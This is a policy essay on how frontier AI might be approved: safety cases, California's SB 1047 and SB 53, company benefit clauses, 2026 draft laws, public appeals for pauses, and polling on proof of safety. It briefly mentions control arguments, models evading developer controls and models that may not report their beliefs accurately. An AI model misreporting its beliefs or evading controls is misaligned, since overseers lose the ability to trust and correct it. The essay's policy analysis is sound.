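Wasil and colleagues suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for catastrophes from biological weapons and for losing control of AI. They point to nuclear power, where American regulators require reactor designs in which core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. No reactor has run for that long, so engineers estimate how often each pump and valve fails and combine the rates. They can do this because they have used similar parts for decades and understand how they break. AI developers don't have comparable knowledge of the components of their systems and how they fail.

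To be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the annual risk is below 1 in 10 million, a developer would have to run its system for about 30 million years without a disaster. A short record without disasters can mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had seen unexpected erosion in the booster rocket seals on earlier shuttle flights, all of which had landed safely. Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, argued that those landings did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers fully understood the erosion.

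So a developer has to rely on reasoning, which may be wrong. Suppose that a safety case concludes that the risk is 1 in 10 million, that there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if there is one. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the stated figure. To get near 1 in 10 million, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a serious flaw to well under 1 in 10,000. Few analyses of anything are that reliable, least of all in a field this young.

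The standard is much easier to meet if the limit is higher. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example, which the flawed argument above would easily satisfy. But they have in mind catastrophes that might kill thousands, and they recommend lower limits for worse ones. A 0.1% chance of extinction means about eight million expected deaths among people now alive. Developers may therefore be unable to show that they meet a limit strict enough for extinction.

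Advocates of these methods acknowledge the gap. Buhl and colleagues write of systems with much more dangerous abilities that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of such systems". Wasil and colleagues say there is no known way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen possible arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three. These papers date from 2024, but Anthropic's 2026 account suggests that the problem has since become more pressing.

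Developers of the most advanced systems can't yet meet the narrower standard either. A breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings might change that by making a strong safety case possible. No discovery about a model would do the same for the net-benefit standard, because researchers would still have no second society without AI to use as a comparison.

Some engineers doubt that safety cases work well even for ordinary machines. They argue that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the document creates a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence exists either way, although practitioners mostly consider the method effective.

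### California's SB 1047

California legislators tried to write such a test into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any model then on sale was thought to have needed. Before training, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues called the requirement nebulous because it did not specify what evidence a developer would need.

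The determination worked as an exemption. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely and follow a written safety protocol. It also couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. In effect, a developer that couldn't make an inability argument had to make a control argument instead.

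Later drafts renamed the determination and then dropped it. Until August 2024, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. After objections from Anthropic and others, legislators replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care. They also abandoned a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm happened.

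Reasonable care is the ordinary test for negligence, and American judges often explain it by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $5 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by two percentage points, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, and a careful company would adopt it. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it prevents $2.5 million, and the company may reasonably do without it. This is a net-benefit test for each precaution instead of for the whole technology. It is much more manageable, but courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt.

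Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people would use them in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

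A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed the bill and cited the lessons of the failed bill, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Under SB 53, a developer has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to show that the risk is below any particular level.

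### Benefit clauses in company policies

Google adopted a net-benefit standard five years before the institute's letter. In its AI Principles of June 2018, the company promised to proceed where it believed "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". This standard was stricter than the institute's in one way, because the benefits had to be substantially larger, but Google only had to believe that they were. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies likely to cause overall harm.

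When Google rewrote the principles in February 2025, it removed that list but kept the comparison. It now develops and deploys AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Dropping the word "downsides" may just be tidier drafting, but a risk is something that might happen, and some downsides are certain, such as the loss of jobs that a product is built to replace. Neither version specifies a baseline, a method of adding up effects or a level of confidence. Google has released every version of Gemini, its main family of models, under this standard and judges its own compliance, so a net-benefit rule is fairly easy for a developer to meet when no one else decides whether it has done so.

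Anthropic has a similar clause in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company says it aims to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The policy is more precise about the procedure than about how to compare the two. It covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate rules and research. So when Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, it can count anything good that the models do but leaves out harms such as lost jobs and worse public debate.

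The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the decision. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic must then use its report to compare itself with its competitors, describe the benefits of continuing and explain what it has done to warn the public. Those benefits may include Anthropic's ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a benefit if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but the company is not well placed to judge that. The argument could also justify almost any release that kept Anthropic close to the leading developers.

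Outside review is required when a model can automate AI research and the published report leaves out information readers need to assess the risk, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers can criticise the report but can't stop a release. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a review in which METR questioned the methodology of one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low.

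The promises about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or show that AI was doubling the pace of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

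In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its promise to have adequate safeguards whatever other companies did. It gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, governments had become less willing to regulate, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic decided against defining its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply.

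Critics such as the policy advocate Nathan Calvin see the change as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop. It is also the closest thing so far to a practical test of the narrower standard, because a company that believed in the standard and had written its own version concluded that it could not promise to meet it alone.

The policy's latest revision also specifies the baseline for measuring faster progress. Suppose other sources of AI progress run out and AI tools make up exactly the difference. Progress is then much faster than it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, because it wants to detect when progress becomes self-reinforcing. That is a sensible reason, but a company that compared progress with what would have happened without the tools could conclude from the same evidence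 that the threshold had been crossed.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI called in 2026 for developers to make safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. Unlike a review just before release, this could catch dangers inside the laboratory, and testers could examine the half-trained model. But the case would have to cover whatever the model might learn before the next review. The developer would therefore need a margin like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, but for a system whose abilities may be changing much faster.

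The standards body that Hassabis proposed would test a model closer to its finished form, but only shortly before release. Neither proposal would make the developer weigh benefits against harms.

Anthropic went further and drafted a law. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress, and Anthropic confirmed the report. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

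Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the laboratories periodically. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

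Fifty deaths is a very low threshold compared with extinction, but the requirements "foreseeable" and "imminent" are much harder to meet. With a safety case, the developer must make its argument before releasing the model, whereas the draft bill allows the release unless the government persuades a judge that a disaster is close. With only the kind of ambiguous evidence that Anthropic describes for biological weapons, the government would probably lose.

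The reported draft therefore imposes half of the burden of proof, since a developer would have to produce evidence but would not lose merely because the evidence was inconclusive. In its June 2026 framework, which it says the bill is based on, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them and publish what they find.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that senators including John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.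 Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in an early outline for legislation, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The fullest summary is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Authorities could block any of these steps if the risk to society was unacceptable or the model's safeguards didn't match its abilities. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.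 Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in many areas.

This comes much closer to affirmative safety than the October draft does. If a model with certain abilities must meet a matching standard before training or release can proceed, the developer may lose if it can't show that the model does, and officials no longer need to prove that a disaster is imminent. Much would still depend on who writes the standards.

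Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work had not improved enough by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

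None of these proposals had become federal law by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says American AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and might resist a bill.

| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Who judges | Status |
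|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles, 2025 | Net benefit | Google | Company policy |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | All benefits against catastrophic risks | Two Anthropic executives, in some cases with the board and trust | Company policy |
| SB 1047, final text | Reasonable care against extreme harm | Courts | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Hassabis's proposal | Safety testing before release | A standards body | Proposal |
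| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent extreme harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft shown to Congress |
| Amodei's November outline | Unacceptable risk in training, internal use or release | A government authority | Outline |

### What the narrow tests leave out

Amodei argues that people who ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks wrongly treat the risk as fixed, when developers can make it much smaller. He is right that a regulator should judge a system together with its safeguards. But some risk remains after the developer has done everything it can, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. People accept a small chance of damage to a reactor's core because they want the electricity, and they would have no reason to accept any chance of it if reactors produced nothing useful.

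A fixed limit can hide this choice. Buhl and colleagues' example limit allows a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 1,000 people in a year, which is 0.0001 expected deaths. A model that exceeded the limit a hundredfold would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. If it also helped doctors save one life a year, it would save a hundred times as many people as it was expected to kill, but it would still fail. Supporters of a strict limit can reply that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths, and that the developer's risk estimate could easily be a hundred times too low. These are good reasons for caution, but a regulator who acts on them is still deciding how much benefit to give up.

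Conversely, a model can pass every test for extreme harm and still leave most people worse off. Wasil and colleagues include some social harms in their illustrative list of limits. They cap the chance of an economic shock for which society is unprepared at 1 in 1,000, and the chance that misinformation seriously threatens democratic institutions at 1 in 10,000. To show that a model meets these limits, a developer would again have to forecast its effects on employment and public debate. The forecasts would also need to be far more precise than an estimate of net benefit, for which 95% confidence might be enough. A regulator who added these harms for completeness would make the narrow standard at least as hard to meet as the broad one.

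Another gap is the danger from models that companies use internally. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Amodei's outline would cover internal use, but it is only a proposal so far.

Others think even a well-run test is the wrong remedy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. He doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and considers even the best practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic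 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under such a ban, a developer could not make a safety case, however good its evidence became.

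## Choosing which argument to make in public

Casar and Sanders's bill openly proposes to outlaw superintelligent AI. The second half of Mowshowitz's objection is that the 2023 letter was less open. He argued that people who want a halt because they fear extinction should say so instead of asking developers to prove that the effects will be positive.

### The case for saying it directly

A standard that its supporters know nobody can meet is in effect a ban. Lawmakers may accept it thinking that good products will pass, and if they later learn that no product could, they may not believe the next warning. Mowshowitz complained that the letter suggested seemingly impossible standards "without owning up to what they would likely mean", although he thought it could be reasonable to want those effects.

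This criticism applies only to people who think the standard is unreachable, and the Future of Life Institute may not have thought so. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute asked for licences that depended on developers proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". It seems to have expected some developers to pass this test, which no longer mentions positive effects.

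A broad standard also invites Aaronson's question about the printing press, which a campaigner who names extinction can answer much more easily. It also holds the people who endorse it to its terms. Suppose the laboratories had paused in 2023, written the protocols that the letter requested, and announced that their systems were now safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A signatory who had never believed that such protocols could exist would have had to explain why they signed a letter asking for them. Because the letter asks for a pause of *at least* six months, the signatory could insist on waiting until adequate protocols exist, but that could mean an indefinite pause, which the letter didn't openly request. Similarly, if a developer published a favourable forecast of jobs and growth, a campaigner who feared extinction would have to argue about employment data.

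Mowshowitz has become harsher about the letter since 2023. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he recalls that he declined to sign it and says he was wrong to be happy that it existed. He thinks it weakened a better statement that followed two months later, and that opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if that person must have wanted a pause in 2023. He may be right, but without the letter, those opponents could have used another text.

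### The case for a broad standard

The accusation of hiding doesn't fit the letter itself very well. Two of its four opening questions were about existential risks, so readers could easily see that the institute feared them.

Many signatories also cared about the other dangers for their own sake. The Future of Life Institute said its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and they didn't all agree with every part. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported it because of existential risk. Six months later, Marcus complained that language models still made things up and that companies disclosed too little about their training data. The political scientist Danielle Allen wanted governments to block bad actors and steer AI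 toward public goods. People like Marcus and Allen ask whether AI does more good than harm because they care about the answer, not as a cover for another argument.

The institute has said the same about itself. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and harm to workers among its concerns, and said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024), who runs the institute, named misinformation, mass automation, terrorist weapons and extreme concentration of power as risks in *The Pause Letter*, but did not mention extinction. A critic could take the omission as more evidence of hiding, but someone who thinks those four dangers are serious enough would probably leave out extinction too.

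A society may also claim a say in matters other than its survival. The letter said that decisions about automating jobs or building our replacements "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Five members of Norway's biotechnology board defended their country's benefit test on similar democratic grounds. This is a good argument for asking the public, but it doesn't establish that a developer must prove anything. If people object that nobody consented, a vote would address that better than a forecast would. A parliament can knowingly approve a change whose results are uncertain, as it does with most large reforms.

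Mowshowitz saw a practical reason to combine the dangers, since a pause in training was the only move readily available against either. But he thought the combination had failed politically, because few people who worried mainly about present harms accepted the "peace offering". The linguist Emily Bender attacked the institute for its longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Narayanan wrote that the letter "repeatedly invokes speculative risks" and ignored the version of each problem that was already hurting people. That June, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, which *Big bang, low bar* later disputed.

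Narayanan's complaint suggests that the letter's focus on the future was more of a problem than its breadth. Its question was about automating *all* the jobs, while he was concerned about the exploitation of workers now. A letter about existing harms might have persuaded him, but it would have been a poor argument for stopping the training of larger models.

### What later appeals asked for

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published the one-sentence statement that Mowshowitz preferred. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement describes the danger openly but proposes no remedy, so a signatory could support a ban, a research grant or no particular policy.

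The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its new statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. An introductory paragraph again mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction. But the ban covers only systems that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, and the statement does not require anyone to show that their effects would be positive. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000.

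The third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came from workers at the AI companies on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories warn that AI development could accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

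| Appeal | Dangers it names | What it asks for | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement, loss of control | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | Confidence in positive effects and manageable risks |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction | Priority for reducing the risk | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Economic, political and security harms, and extinction | A ban on developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
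| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI progress beyond human understanding or control | Tools for a possible slowdown | None |

Nate Soares thought the 2026 letter was progress but "a far cry from real candor". In a commentary reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he objected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He would have written instead that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

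Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better, but supported the version that the employees published. He called its wording "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and said this was correct, because "stop" would have lost many signatures. The ambiguity brought together people who want different things. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, thinks we may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

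This is partly inconsistent with what Mowshowitz wrote in 2023, when he wanted people to name the danger that motivated them. But the employees were vague only about their reasons, and they wanted the tools they asked for. In 2023, a person who wanted a permanent halt could sign a letter that asked for a six-month pause and a test. Being vague about what you want is worse than being vague about why you want it, because it misleads people about what they would get by agreeing.

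### Whether anyone could meet the 2025 conditions

Russell signed the superintelligence statement and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement calls for a prohibition, so Russell's description is accurate only if someone could meet the conditions for lifting it.

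There is no scientific consensus on safety now, as the latest AI Impacts survey showed, but one could form if someone discovered a reliable way to control powerful systems. The statement requires only "broad" consensus, so a few dissenters could not block it. Researchers would have to agree only about safety, not about wages or public debate. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and expects that people would instead have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

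The difficulty is getting the evidence. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected specifically to waiting until safety is proven. "I don't understand how existing research could really proceed", he wrote. Researchers could still study weaker systems under the ban, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods that work on those may fail on a superintelligence. If they are right, and other scientists come to agree, getting the evidence needed to lift the ban might require breaking it.

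Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said we should never build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he assumed the institute had added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects Ball would have objected anyway. Still, the exchange is some evidence for the candour claim, because Ball said he most disliked the conditions that were supposed to make the ban more acceptable.

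The printing press objection also applies to the second condition. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met these criteria, given that new technologies so often cause moral panics. Electricity has strong public support today, but nobody needed that support to build a generator. The statement also doesn't specify which countries' publics have to agree. *The perpetual technological cage* defends requiring a global consensus on the grounds that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. If every country had to consent, one hostile government could keep the ban in place forever.

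Within one country, though, public support is much easier to establish than net benefit. A referendum or an act of parliament could settle the question of support even if economists still disagreed about jobs. Voters could refuse because they feared for their work, or accept because they wanted cures. The 2025 statement therefore still takes account of society as a whole, as the letter did, but doesn't require a forecast that nobody can make.

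Ball also objected that enforcing a real ban would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the details later. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. That seems right, since a country can ban child labour on its own, but a ban on superintelligence fails if one country ignores it.

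Ball later joined OpenAI and signed the 2026 letter, saying that a plan for slowing down was necessary even if nobody ever used it.

### Experiments on how people respond

Campaigners might have a good reason to avoid talking about extinction if it distracted people from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested whether it does. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

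The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-values correct for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
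| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction hypothesis, and it did not reappear. The unadjusted p-value for the third experiment, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so another drop that large looks unlikely. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

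These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether years of warnings about extinction have taken money or officials' time away from other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this gap. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. But this conclusion also depends on the choice of baseline, because attention might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

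Even if talk of extinction does no damage, it may not persuade anyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they count themselves among those "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

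They advise campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. This is close to what Mowshowitz objected to. It seems honest enough when the everyday harm justifies the rule, as when a campaigner cites a teenager's suicide to support safety testing. It is much less honest to cite the same suicide to support a worldwide halt that only the risk of extinction could justify.

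Messages about jobs don't always work, either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which people read that AI would threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the nearest date were not significantly more alarmed. The experiment compared dates rather than topics, so it doesn't contradict Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking.

A real incident may make warnings of catastrophe more persuasive. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups run by Engagious, a message-testing firm, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, the script backed its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead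 and saw what it called a sizeable effect. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

The incident may not explain the whole result, because Engagious published no effect sizes and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, such as incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner can win support for those policies without mentioning extinction, but none of the six is a halt.

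### Polls on proof of safety

Polls suggest that Americans favor making developers prove safety first, though the result depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute's own poll, released with the 2025 statement, reported that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. A reader commenting on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a version in which the same 64% want to wait "until it is proven", a stricter condition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed. The 64% probably includes them, because the Center for AI Safety describes the larger group as opposed "at least until" someone proves it safe.

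Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark used this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who are undecided or who want fast but regulated development.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies and polls on advanced AI. The survey ran on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. In it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Questions that only ask people to agree tend to produce high figures, because agreeing is easy and doesn't require giving anything up.

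The institute also made voters choose between policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | 12% |

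A campaigner for a ban could quote the 63%, and an opponent the 21%. Most of these voters seem to want safeguards and to choose a ban only when the alternative is no rules. Change Research's February poll of 1,741 registered voters, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also found general support for safety rules even if they slowed development.

None of these questions was about whether a developer should have to show that its model will do more good than harm. The comparison with new drugs comes closest, since drug companies have to prove a benefit. But many voters probably think of drug review mainly as a check on safety.
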